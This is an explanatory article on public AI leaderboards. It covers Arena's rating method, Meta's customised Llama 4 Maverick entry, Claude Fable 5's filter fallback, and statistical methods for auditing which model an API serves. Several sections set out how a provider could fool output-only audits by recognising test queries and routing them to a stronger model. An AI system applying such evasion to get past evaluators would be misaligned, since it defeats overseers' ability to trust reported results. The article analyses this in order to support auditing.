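# Gaming of Public AI Leaderboards: What a Score Can Prove, Why Labs Report Selectively, and How Results Could Be Audited

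## How public leaderboards produce a score

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, which researchers use to compare different AI systems. A leaderboard is a public ranking of AI systems by benchmark score or by people's votes. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how benchmarks have influenced the direction of AI research for decades. In 1987 a speech-to-text benchmark from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency showed that the best AI of the day could not beat simple statistical methods, and the result contributed to a long slump in funding. In 2012 a neural network far outperformed its rivals on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images, and started the boom in deep learning.

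Most systems that leaderboards now rank are large language models. Such a model consists of its weights, billions of numbers set during training, and needs powerful servers to run. The provider is the company or group that submits a model or serves it to users, and the operator is the organisation that runs the leaderboard. Providers of the leading models mostly keep the weights private and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers online.

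A test also needs a harness, the software that gives a model its tasks, tools and limits, and collects its answers. For a multiple-choice question, the harness mainly passes on the text and reads off a letter. For a programming task, it may let the model run commands and correct its mistakes over hundreds of steps, so the score depends on the harness as well as the model.

Anyone who tests a model through an API alone is doing output-only evaluation, which means they judge the model only by its answers, without access to its weights, its servers or the records of the run.

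### Who controls the test

In the simplest arrangement, a lab tests its own model and publishes the score when it announces the release. The lab picks the benchmarks, harness, settings and number of attempts, runs the model on its own servers, and decides which results to publish. Outsiders can repeat the test if the questions are public, but they test whatever the lab is serving to customers at the time, often with a different harness, so a gap between the two scores could have several explanations.

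An independent tester chooses the questions and grades the answers instead of leaving this to the model's provider. One of the best known is Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and publishes an overall Intelligence Index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the index combines nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). Most are scored by pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed, averaged over any repeats. For instance, Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. Each model tries every task three times, and the benchmark makes up 10% of the index, so one more success among the 198 attempts adds about 0.05 points on a scale of 100.

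Artificial Analysis writes the prompts, uses some non-public questions and, for some evaluations, supplies the harness. In its test of business tasks, the model gets up to 500 turns per task in a closed computing environment with no internet connection. The provider still has a good deal of control, because its servers return the answers and Artificial Analysis follows the lab's recommendation on temperature, a setting for how random the choice of words is. Some of the grading also depends on providers, since the judges in the business test are commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

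The release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed how a provider's systems can affect an evaluation. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the model before release and placed it first, with 64.9 points on the version of the index then in use. In about 8% of the tasks, however, Anthropic's safety filters had sent the request to a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, a practice called fallback. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* explains that most other evaluators also reached Fable 5 through the API, where flagged prompts were refused unless the evaluator had turned fallback on. Evaluators could choose how to score refusals and fallback answers, but Anthropic's filters determined which prompts led to them.

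Arena, the best-known leaderboard that ranks models by votes, has no fixed questions. It began in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project led from the University of California, Berkeley, under the name LMSYS. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) published the first ranking, which covered nine open models and used 4,700 votes from the opening week. The project later became a company, LMArena, which then shortened its name to Arena. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) put the company's annualised revenue at $100 million.

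A visitor to the site types any request and sees answers from two models side by side, under the labels Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation, and then votes for A, for B, for a tie or for "both are bad". As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out, the platform chooses the pair and reveals the names only after the vote, so that nobody can judge a model by its reputation. Arena also lets people pick two named models and compare them, but Arena's *FAQ* states that only votes on anonymous answers count towards the ranking. (An agent leaderboard that Arena added in June 2026 works differently: it draws on behaviour such as retries and file downloads as well as on votes.)

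Control is more divided on Arena. Users supply the questions and vote on the answers, while Arena selects the pairs of models, filters out suspicious votes and computes the ranking. In the first weeks Arena also ran the models. Zheng and colleagues served all nine with their own software, so they knew exactly which weights had produced each answer. That changed as commercial models joined. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that proprietary models, whose weights are secret, accounted for 54.3% to 70.1% of the battle data from January 2024 to March 2025. (Several of these researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena.) For a proprietary model, Arena forwards the user's request to the provider and displays the response. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, also allowed the provider to choose a system prompt,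 the standing instructions that precede a conversation.

Testers can download a model with open weights, run it on their own machines and keep a record of what they ran. But most of the top-ranked models are proprietary, and their weights and servers stay with the provider whether the lab, an independent company or the public does the judging.

### From votes to ratings

A benchmark score is usually a percentage of tasks. Votes between pairs need more work, because a plain count of wins would favour a model that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives every competitor one number for its strength and derives the chance of a win from the difference between two such numbers. On the scale familiar from chess ratings, the formula is

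P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is A's rating minus B's. With equal ratings, d is 0 and each model wins half the time. For a gap of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is about 0.64, so the higher-rated model should win 64% of the votes. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Statisticians often write the same model with powers of e, as Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, do. To get from their version to the chess scale one multiplies by 400/ln 10, or roughly 174, and adds a constant, a conversion that *ArtifactArena* (2026), a ranking of models by the physical designs they produce, spells out. The constant is arbitrary. A rating of 1500 has no meaning by itself, and only the gaps between models carry information.

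The rating gaps near the top are small. The table applies the formula to text ratings that Arena listed in 2026, with Claude Fable 5 at 1506.

| Opponent of Claude Fable 5 | Rating | Gap | Expected share of wins for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1505 | 1 | 50% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1475 | 31 | 54% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1317 | 189 | 75% |

A computer finds the ratings by starting from a guess and calculating the probability that the formula gives each recorded vote. It then adjusts all the ratings together until the full set of votes is as likely as possible, a method called maximum likelihood. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. If there were only two models and one won 64 of 100 votes, their ratings would be 100 points apart. The method can also compare two models that were never matched against each other, as long as a chain of common opponents connects them.

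Arena at first used the Elo system from chess, which updates both players' ratings after every game and so gives recent games more weight. That suits people, whose skill rises and falls. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that Arena replaced Elo because the operator has the full history of votes and because a model with fixed weights does not improve with practice. The post also warns that a company can alter a model behind its API without notice. LMSYS had pooled the votes for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Once it separated them, the March 2023 version scored 1201 and its June replacement 1152. LMSYS could not at first tell whether the model had become worse or the voters had changed, so it put the older version back online to collect new votes.

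### What the margin of error covers

Every rating comes from a limited number of votes, and a different set of votes would have given a somewhat different rating. Arena therefore publishes a 95% confidence interval with each one. If it repeatedly collected new votes and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the rating that unlimited voting would produce. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the company's public ranking code, shows Gemini 2.5 Pro with a rating of 1124.07 and an interval from 1117.61 to 1130.53. The code gives a variance of 10.85. The square root, about 3.3 points, is the standard error, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the rating.

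Newer entries have much wider intervals. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears on the leaderboard. With 1,000 votes, a model that wins about half its battles against opponents with well-established ratings has an interval of roughly 21 points either way. Halving that interval takes four times as many votes. Singh and colleagues saw this uncertainty in March 2025, when they submitted the same model to Arena twice without saying that the entries were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between.

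Since a difference of that size can be due to chance, Arena also publishes a rank spread, the best and worst places a model could hold given all the models' intervals. A model's best place is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Arena regards two models as tied when their rank spreads overlap, so the model listed first may be tied with others below it.

The interval allows for chance in the votes but not for errors in the Bradley-Terry model's assumptions. Two of these are that each AI model's strength stays the same throughout and that one number is enough to describe it, so that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, A also tends to beat C. The second is a simplification, since one model may write better code and another better poetry.

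The assumption that matters most for gaming is unbiased sampling, meaning that the results used to calculate a score must be a fair sample of how the model performs. On Arena, Chiang and colleagues showed closely matched models more often because votes on those pairs provide more information. To correct for the uneven sampling, they divided the weight of each vote by the probability of showing that pair. If one pair appears ten times as often as another, each of its votes counts a tenth as much. According to Arena's policy, the scores therefore remain unbiased however it sets the sampling probabilities.

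The argument is sound for the choice of pairs, because Arena knows those probabilities. Other distortions need separate corrections. LMSYS (2024) introduced an adjustment for the length and formatting of answers, so that a model gains less from long replies with many headings and lists. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began turning some ordinary one-model chats into battles in 2026 and found two more biases in the new votes. The answer on the left had an advantage, and so did models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term to the calculation for each bias.

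All of these corrections apply to votes that Arena has and uses. Reweighting cannot correct for results left out of the public ranking, as when a provider tests several versions of a model privately and releases only the one with the best score. The published rating then comes from a selected sample, but its confidence interval does not widen to reflect that selection.

Each of these kinds of score is evidence about the quality of the answers received. It does not show which system gave them, since the provider can change the model, its instructions or the fallback without changing the name. It also does not show how many attempts the provider made before the one it published, or whether the system worked out its answers, recalled them from training data or found them during the test.

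## Which system a leaderboard entry refers to

Model identity is the question of whether the system that an evaluator tested is the one that the leaderboard names and the provider offers to the public. For two tests to concern the same system, they must have all of the following in common:

- the weights, since any further training changes the numbers and produces a different model
- the version date, since a provider can update a model or its filters without renaming it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 in 2023
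- the numerical precision, or how many bits the server uses for each weight (providers sometimes round the weights to save memory, which can change some answers)
- the system prompt
- the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through a problem in writing before it answers
- the tools, such as web search or a program for running code
- the harness
- the routing, or the rules that decide which model answers a given request

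Some of these settings can change a score by more than the gap between rival models. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at all five of its effort settings and got index scores from 58 to 66. At maximum effort Fable 5.1 ranked first, ahead of Claude Opus 5 (63) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (61). At low effort it would have ranked below both. The model wrote about eleven times as much text at maximum effort as at low effort.

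Scores also depend on the tools and harness a model uses. In the labs' own figures, collected by R&D World (2026), Claude Mythos 5 scored 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with them on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. On BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts online, it scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% when several agents worked together.

### Three meanings of "the same model"

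People who say that two tests used the same model may mean that the weights were the same, that the service was the same or that the behaviour was the same. The weights are the same if every number in the two models matches. The service is the same if everything on the list above matches. Two systems A and B have the same behaviour if they would give any answer y to any request x with equal probability:

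P_A(y | x) = P_B(y | x) for every x and y

If the service is the same, the weights and behaviour are too, although individual answers may differ because models generate text partly at random. Systems with the same weights can behave differently. For example, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share all their weights, but Fable 5 has extra safety filters. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, an earlier version of the command-line test, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Similar scores don't mean that the weights are the same, since a benchmark covers only a small part of what people might ask.

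Under the definition used here, a leaderboard entry refers to a given model only if the tested system is the same service. For a proprietary model, the tested system must be the configuration that customers get. A provider of open weights releases a file that other people run with their own prompts and at their own numerical precision. A leaderboard entry for such a model should at least use the released weights, and the tester should publish the other settings.

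### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model with downloadable weights, in April 2025. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, wrote in an announcement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison that Maverick offered excellent performance for its cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That rating put the experimental version in second place. Al-Dahle thus used the rating of a different version to support a claim about the value of the downloadable model.

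Meta disclosed that the tested system differed from the public release. The announcement called it an experimental chat version, and its name on Arena was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming* adds that fine print in Meta's materials described this version as "optimized for conversationality". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the name was accurate and that Arena's rules did not expressly forbid customised versions, but that Meta had not mentioned that the result did not apply to the freely available model. A careful reader could therefore work out that Arena had ranked a different system, but nobody could tell how the public release would have done, because Arena had not yet ranked it.

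Two days after the launch, Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". It said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a model customised to appeal to human voters. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and promised to update its policies and add the downloadable version. According to The Decoder (2025), the battles showed that the experimental version consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted answers, with frequent emoticons.

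By 11 April the downloadable version was on the leaderboard in 32nd place, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Many of the models above it had been available for months. Its rating is usually given as about 1273, which is less well documented than the rank and would put it 144 points below the experimental version. With that gap, the rating formula predicts that the experimental version would win about 70% of votes against the downloadable one (1/(1 + 10^(−144/400)) ≈ 0.70). If the 1273 figure is off by 20 points in either direction, the expected share is still between 67% and 72%. The gap is also far larger than the 17 points that separated two identical entries in the test by Singh and colleagues.

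Meta responded that it tries out many versions of its models. Singh and colleagues later found that it had tested 27 private variants on Arena before the launch. Al-Dahle also denied a separate accusation, that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test questions. People who tried the released model had been getting worse results than Meta reported, and Al-Dahle attributed such gaps to differences between cloud services, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*. This explanation is reasonable when several companies run the same weights, because their software and numerical precision may differ, but it does not explain the gap on Arena, where Meta had entered a customised version.

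In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks to improve the scores. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that the "results were fudged a little bit". LeCun was a senior insider, but Al-Dahle ran the division that built Llama 4, and LeCun was leaving to start his own company. The quoted remarks do not name the models or the benchmarks. The Arena entry is a documented case of what LeCun describes, but his statement is the only evidence that it happened on other benchmarks.

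If LeCun is right, the published results for Maverick did not describe any single system. Suppose one variant scores 80 on conversation and 60 on coding, and another scores 60 on conversation and 80 on coding. Each averages 70. A lab that reports the better result on each test under one name appears to have a model that averages 80, although it has no such model.

### Claude Fable 5 and its fallback

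The leaderboard entry for Llama 4 referred to a customised version instead of the public model, and the provider did not make this clear enough. Claude Fable 5 is a harder case because a second model answered some of the questions, and both the provider and the evaluator disclosed this.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use in June 2026, alongside Mythos 5 for a small group of approved organisations. Its system card (a lab's report on its tests of a model) describes them as "two configurations of a new large language model" (Anthropic, 2026). Fable 5 comes with classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests for certain topics, including cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to train rival models on Claude's answers. When a classifier flags a request, Fable 5 does not answer it.

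What happens next depends on how the customer uses the model. In Anthropic's web, desktop and mobile apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the app tells the user. In the API, this fallback is off by default, and the developer receives a refusal with a stated reason. Some other interfaces always switch to Opus and log the change. An app user and a developer who keeps the default settings therefore get different services under the name Fable 5.

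The service also changed after launch. Within two days, Anthropic had changed the safeguard for requests about developing advanced AI so that it triggered a fallback to Opus. It later adjusted the biology filters to flag fewer harmless questions. Artificial Analysis reported a score of 53% for Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam in June and 55.5% in September. It did not explain the increase, which could have come from the new filters, a change in how it ran the test, or chance.

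Artificial Analysis disclosed the fallback for both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The later model could fall back to either Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives a separate rate for GDPval-AA, a test of professional work such as preparing documents. The published rates use different units:

| Model | What the rate covers | Share with fallback | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
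| Fable 5 | Customers' sessions | Under 5% of sessions | Anthropic |
| Fable 5 | Intelligence Index | About 8% of tasks | Artificial Analysis |
| Fable 5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 9% of tasks | Artificial Analysis |
| Fable 5 | GDPval-AA | 2% of tasks | Artificial Analysis |
| Fable 5.1 | Intelligence Index | About 4% of output tokens | Artificial Analysis |

These figures are consistent. Fallback rates for tasks vary by subject, and most of the fallbacks in the index came from science questions. The rate for Fable 5.1 is based on tokens (words or parts of words), so it measures how much of the text the Opus models wrote. Readers cannot infer from it that Fable 5.1 triggered the filters half as often as Fable 5, because answers to flagged tasks may be short or very long.

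The rate per session is the hardest to interpret. Heloir Yan argues in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that 5% is a comfortable figure for someone chatting with the model but means something different for a job that runs unattended for eight hours. Probability supports this. If each request has an independent chance p of triggering a filter, the chance of at least one fallback in n requests is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.1%, the chance of a fallback is about 5% in a session of 50 requests and 39% in one of 500. The owner of a long job can therefore learn very little from an average over all sessions, most of which may be short.

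### How much the second model can contribute

On a simple accuracy test, where each question is worth the same and the score is the percentage of correct answers, the fallback rate limits how much of the score the second model can have earned. Let f be the share of questions that it answered, b its accuracy on those questions, and a the main model's accuracy on the rest. The total score is

S = (1 − f)a + fb

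The second model contributes fb to the score. Since b is at most 1, fb is at most f, so a fallback share of 8% accounts for at most 8 points out of 100. On Humanity's Last Exam, the Fable 5 entry scored 53% with a fallback share of 9%. Even if Opus 4.8 answered all of its questions correctly, Fable 5 still earned 44 points on the other 91% of questions, so its accuracy on them was at least 48%. Opus 4.8 alone scored about 46% on the whole test. This suggests that Fable 5 was the stronger model, though the questions it answered may have been easier than the ones that went to Opus 4.8.

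The limit applies only roughly to the Intelligence Index, which at that time combined ten tests, some of them not scored by simple accuracy. Still, 8 points is more than Fable 5's lead of about 5 points over GPT-5.5, so the fallback rate alone cannot show that Fable 5 would have stayed first if Artificial Analysis had counted each flagged task as a failure.

Falling back to Opus 4.8 can't lower a score compared with a refusal that counts as zero, but it probably lowers the score on average compared with an answer from Fable 5's own weights without the filters. This may be why Fable 5 scored below Mythos 5 on Terminal-Bench.

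### Whether to rank models or services

Evaluators disagreed about what a score for Fable 5 should measure. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* distinguishes "pure" from "practical" evaluations. Pure evaluations try to measure Fable 5 without any influence from Opus 4.8, while practical ones accept refusals and fallback as part of the product.

The case for ranking models is that many people use benchmarks to find out what a trained model can do. A researcher who wants to know how fast AI is improving, or how dangerous a model would be if someone got around its filters, needs a score for the weights. If a filter blocks a biology question, the researcher can't tell whether the model could have answered it. Filters can also change from week to week while the weights stay the same. At the extreme, if leaderboards ranked services, a company could enter a program that forwards each question to whichever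 rival's model is best at it, and get credit for models it did not build.

On the other side, customers pay for the whole service, and a refusal hurts them even if the model could have answered correctly. Outsiders also could not measure the weights alone, because Mythos 5 was not open to the public. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that a score without the filters describes a system the public cannot use, while a score with the filters may go out of date when Anthropic adjusts them. It concludes that evaluators should report both a model's best performance and the performance developers can rely on.

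Evaluators handled fallback differently. Artificial Analysis included the answers from Opus 4.8 and published one combined score. Vals AI, a company that tests models on economically useful tasks, published two sets of results, one with fallback and one that counted every refusal as a failure. The scores on its overall index were nearly the same, 75.14% with fallback and 74.92% without. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with fallback, ranking second, and 55.56% without, ranking 94th. By the formula above, this drop of 37.6 points means that Opus 4.8 answered at least 37.6% of the questions. A fallback rate of 8% across a whole index can therefore include a much higher rate on one of its parts.

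The 55.56% score counts refusals as failures, so it reflects what a developer gets from the API without turning fallback on, rather than the model alone. It is not evidence that Fable 5 knows less science than the 93 models ranked above it.

Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, came closer to isolating the model by separating the tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of them in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness and 15.8% for Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. When the tasks that Opus 4.8 had taken over were included, Fable 5 scored 22.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 24.0%. Restricting every model to the same tasks makes the comparison fairer but leaves out the subjects that the filters cover, so the result applies to a narrower test. The comparison still depends on the two companies' harnesses.

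The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, did not publish a verified score. Anthropic required customers to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days, and the foundation did not want to hand over its private questions.

Ranking services is more workable for a public leaderboard because services are what outside evaluators can test. This is fair to other providers only if the entry states which models took part and how often. With that information, a combined score supports a claim about the product, but a claim about the weights requires a test without fallback. For the blocked subjects, that test requires access that only the provider can give.

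### How Fable 5.2 is listed

Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* currently lists the model, which Anthropic released in November 2026, as "Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback)" and ranks it first of 74 with a score of 65. The label gives the effort setting and shows that other models may have answered, but not which ones. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* names them, explaining that in most applications Opus 4.8 handles flagged cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 handles flagged biology requests. API customers have to configure fallback themselves, and those who don't are using a different service from the one ranked first.

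The score of 65 is also not comparable to the 66 that Fable 5.1 received in September, because Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt the index on 27 October, replacing or revising several tests. The leading model on the new version at that point, Claude Opus 5.5, scored only 58.

Anthropic's results table for Fable 5.2 mixes configurations but labels them. Scores are with safeguards on unless a note indicates otherwise. For Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks, the Fable 5.2 column gives 74.6% and adds 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, the version with fewer restrictions. For two cybersecurity tests and one protein design test, the column contains only a Mythos 5.2 score, marked as such, so a customer cannot learn from it how the public model would perform on them. Readers also depend on the provider to label scores correctly. Two days after publishing the system card for Fable 5, Anthropic corrected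 figures in three sections that used the name Mythos instead of Fable.

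## Why answers alone cannot prove which model gave them

An outsider checking which model a provider serves can usually see only the answers its API returns. Suppose a lab has a strong model, A, that is expensive to run and a weaker model, B, that is cheap. The lab advertises A and sends it every request from leaderboards, but sends its customers' requests to B. The leaderboards get the same answers as they would if the lab served A to everyone, so they cannot tell from those answers that customers are getting B.

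### The argument step by step

The argument has three premises:

1. The provider can recognise test queries.
2. The auditor sees only the outputs.
3. The provider controls the routing and can send any request to any model.

Let T be the set of test queries. An honest provider answers every query x with probabilities P_A(y | x). A switching provider does the same when x is in T, and uses P_B(y | x) for everything else. Because their probabilities match on the test queries, both providers are equally likely to produce any record of questions and answers the auditor might collect.

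A test is a rule for deciding from such a record whether to accuse the provider. Since both providers produce the same records with the same probabilities, an auditor who uses the rule will accuse both equally often. If the auditor sets the rule to accuse an honest provider at most 5% of the time, the auditor will catch the switching provider at most 5% of the time. More queries or a better statistical method would not change this.

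*Trust from afar*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, concludes that no statistical test can by itself rule out a switch of models at audit time. More formal schemes have the same gap. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) gives guarantees that hold even if the model's owner is dishonest, but only if the model stays fixed from before the audit, so they don't cover an owner who can change the model after learning the audit questions.

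The outputs still prove that the provider has some system that can give those answers, but not that anyone else can use it.

### Where each premise can fail

A provider can recognise a test query by its text or by its sender. Anyone can read the text of a public benchmark, so the provider can match incoming queries against it. Arena queries are hard to recognise by their wording, but the provider can see where the requests come from. Recognition is easiest before launch, because an unreleased model has no customers and nearly every outside request for it comes from a tester.

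The first premise fails when test queries look like ordinary traffic. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) says that, besides wording the queries naturally, an auditor would have to vary the locations, IP addresses, accounts and usage patterns behind them. Disguising only some of the queries still helps. If a provider recognises 90% of 500 test queries, the other 50 go to model B, and the answers give the auditor information about it.

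Detection also depends on which questions are asked. In experiments with variants of GPT-2, an early, small language model, *Trust from afar* found that the type of challenge affected detection more than the type of alteration did. One system switched models to pass challenges made of repeated tokens, but a single challenge of mixed types exposed it.

The second premise fails if the auditor can inspect the weights or the server logs. It weakens if the API returns more than text, such as the probability of each word or the number of tokens billed. A dishonest provider can falsify those numbers too, but then it has to keep them consistent with the answers. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) deals with coding agents, which run on the developer's own computer and call a remote model. An auditor watching such an agent work can see every message, command and changed file, but still cannot see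 the remote weights, logs or routing. The paper therefore treats its verdicts as evidence about behaviour and not as proof of which weights ran.

Testers have more than the answers to go on when they run downloaded weights on their own machines, as LMSYS did in 2023, or when secure hardware or a cryptographic proof ties each answer to a particular model. Neither is usual for proprietary models.

### Testing whether two sets of answers match

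If the provider does not recognise the test queries, statistics can help. In 2025 Cai and colleagues, whose work Ristea and Mavroudis summarise, stated the problem as a choice between two hypotheses:

H₀: P_actual(y | x) = P_specified(y | x) for every x

H₁: the two differ for some x

An audit of a model API tests the null hypothesis that the model being served behaves the same as the one advertised. Cai and colleagues concluded that software alone cannot reliably detect subtle substitutions. They trained classifiers to distinguish text written by quantized models, whose weights have been rounded to fewer bits, from text written by the originals. The classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

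A difference too small to show in one answer may still show in several hundred. This is the idea behind model equality testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed as a practical way to test H₀. The auditor chooses some prompts, collects several answers to each from a trusted copy of the model and several more from the API, and calculates a distance between the two collections:

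D = (average similarity between two reference answers) + (average similarity between two API answers) − 2 × (average similarity between a reference answer and an API answer)

In a simple example, one prompt asks for a colour, and two answers have similarity 1 if they are the same and 0 if not. The reference model answers "blue" 80% of the time and "green" 20% of the time, so two of its answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The API gives each colour half the time, so the probability of a match is 0.5, both for two of its answers and for one answer from each source. The distance is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. If the API had the same 80/20 split, the distance would be 0.

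For longer answers, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two texts have the same token or character. Even samples from the same model differ by chance, so the auditor also measures the distances between many pairs of samples from the reference model. If the distance between the API's sample and the reference sample is larger than 95% of those distances, the test rejects H₀, with a false alarm rate of 5%.

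In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test detected quantization or watermarking (adding a hidden statistical pattern to the text) in about three trials out of four (median power 77.4%). It was much weaker when the only change was to 16-bit precision. It detected every swap between different models, except for some pairs within Meta's Llama family, where its power was about 75%.

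Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, each of them one company's service for one model. Nine companies were serving four Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 of the 31 endpoints gave answers that did not match Meta's published weights. The rule was lenient, since an endpoint failed only if it differed from the model at both full and 16-bit precision. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Only two of the companies had disclosed any change that could affect the answers. (Liang co-founded one of the nine, Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.)

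A failed test does not reveal the cause, which could be quantization, a hidden system prompt, a wrong setting or another model. A pass is even weaker evidence, because the alteration may be too small to detect with the number of samples used, and the distance Gao and colleagues use can be zero even when two distributions differ.

### An unreleased model has no reference copy

Model equality testing needs a trusted copy of the model. For Llama, anyone can download the weights from Meta. An auditor who suspects a reseller of a proprietary model can collect reference answers from the developer's own API. If the auditor suspects the developer, there is no independent copy. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* has to assume that its reference model is labeled correctly when it collects the reference data, so any later verdict depends on that label.

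Private testing on Arena is the extreme case, because nobody outside the lab has a copy of the model. An operator could save answers from the anonymous model and compare them with answers from the public one after launch. Model equality testing only compares answers to the same prompt, so the operator would need to ask the anonymous model the same questions several times. Ordinary votes would probably provide few repeats, because each user types something different. The comparison would at least reveal an undisclosed difference like the one between Meta's two versions of Llama 4 Maverick, but too late for anyone who relied on the ranking at launch.

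### When the provider swaps only some requests

A provider can send only a random share q of requests to another model. The probability that n test queries all reach the genuine model is then (1 − q)^n. If the provider swaps 1% of requests, an auditor who sends 30 queries has a 0.99^30 ≈ 74% chance of seeing only the genuine model's answers. The auditor would need 299 queries to have a 95% chance of getting at least one swapped answer.

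Even then, the auditor has to recognise the swapped answer. Suppose that a detector flags 50% of swapped answers and, by mistake, 5% of genuine ones. It would flag 5% of an honest provider's answers and 5.45% of the answers from a provider that swaps 1%. The auditor would need about 26,000 queries to catch the swapping provider 95% of the time while accusing an honest one only 5% of the time. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests whether an endpoint is consistent with its claimed model and also estimates what share of the requests went elsewhere.

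These calculations assume the swaps are random. A provider can also route by subject, as Anthropic openly did with Fable 5, and then the result depends on what the auditor asks. A test with no biology or security questions could run for 26,000 queries without triggering a fallback.

Randomly swapping in another model's answers on rare occasions matters less for a leaderboard score than for a customer. By the same limit that applies to Fable 5's fallback, swapping 1% of the answers moves an accuracy score by at most 1 point. The more serious risk for rankings is that a lab gives the leaderboard one model and the public another, which is the case the indistinguishability argument covers.

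### Fingerprints in one-word answers

Fingerprinting identifies a model from statistical regularities in its answers, which can be simple. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked models 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47, and GPT-4o mostly chose 37, 42 or 57.

Bruckner sent ten such tasks in four languages to 165 models through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers. Collecting the answers cost less than $35. To verify a claim, the auditor compares the endpoint's answers with a stored profile of the claimed model and accepts the claim if the distance is below a threshold. With the threshold set to make the two error rates equal, the test rejected 7.3% of true claims and accepted 7.3% of false ones.

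The practical meaning of such a rate depends on how common false claims are. If 50 of 1,000 endpoints made false claims, the test would catch about 46 of them but also flag about 69 of the 950 honest ones, so most flagged endpoints would be honest. The test is good enough for deciding which endpoints to examine more closely, but not for a public accusation.

These fingerprints also leave out reasoning, the mode used by leaderboard entries that rank first at maximum effort. Bruckner switched reasoning off, and excluded models whose reasoning could not be switched off, because a word chosen after long reasoning comes from a different process.

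Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, kept each model's default reasoning setting and used 96 requests, nearly all in the form "Name a smell. Reply with one word only." Models mostly agree on such questions, but each has a few habits of its own. Where most models answer "lavender", for instance, one may keep answering "petrichor". Parikh records how often each model gives each answer and then looks for the model most likely to have given a new set of answers. If one model said "petrichor" in six of eight samples and another never did, a new "petrichor" makes the first about 61 times as likely as the second. (The ratio is 6.1 to 0.1, since the method adds 0.1 to every count so that one unusual answer cannot rule a model out.)

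With 40 answers, the method picked the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of trials, compared with 1.1% for guessing. A system prompt lowered the accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points. In October 2026 Parikh applied it to 96 endpoints of 13 open models on OpenRouter, and 92 matched the model they claimed to serve. The other four had different explanations:

| Claimed model | Closest match | Parikh's conclusion |
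|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | Another company's model under the wrong name |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | Probably the claimed model with reasoning off |
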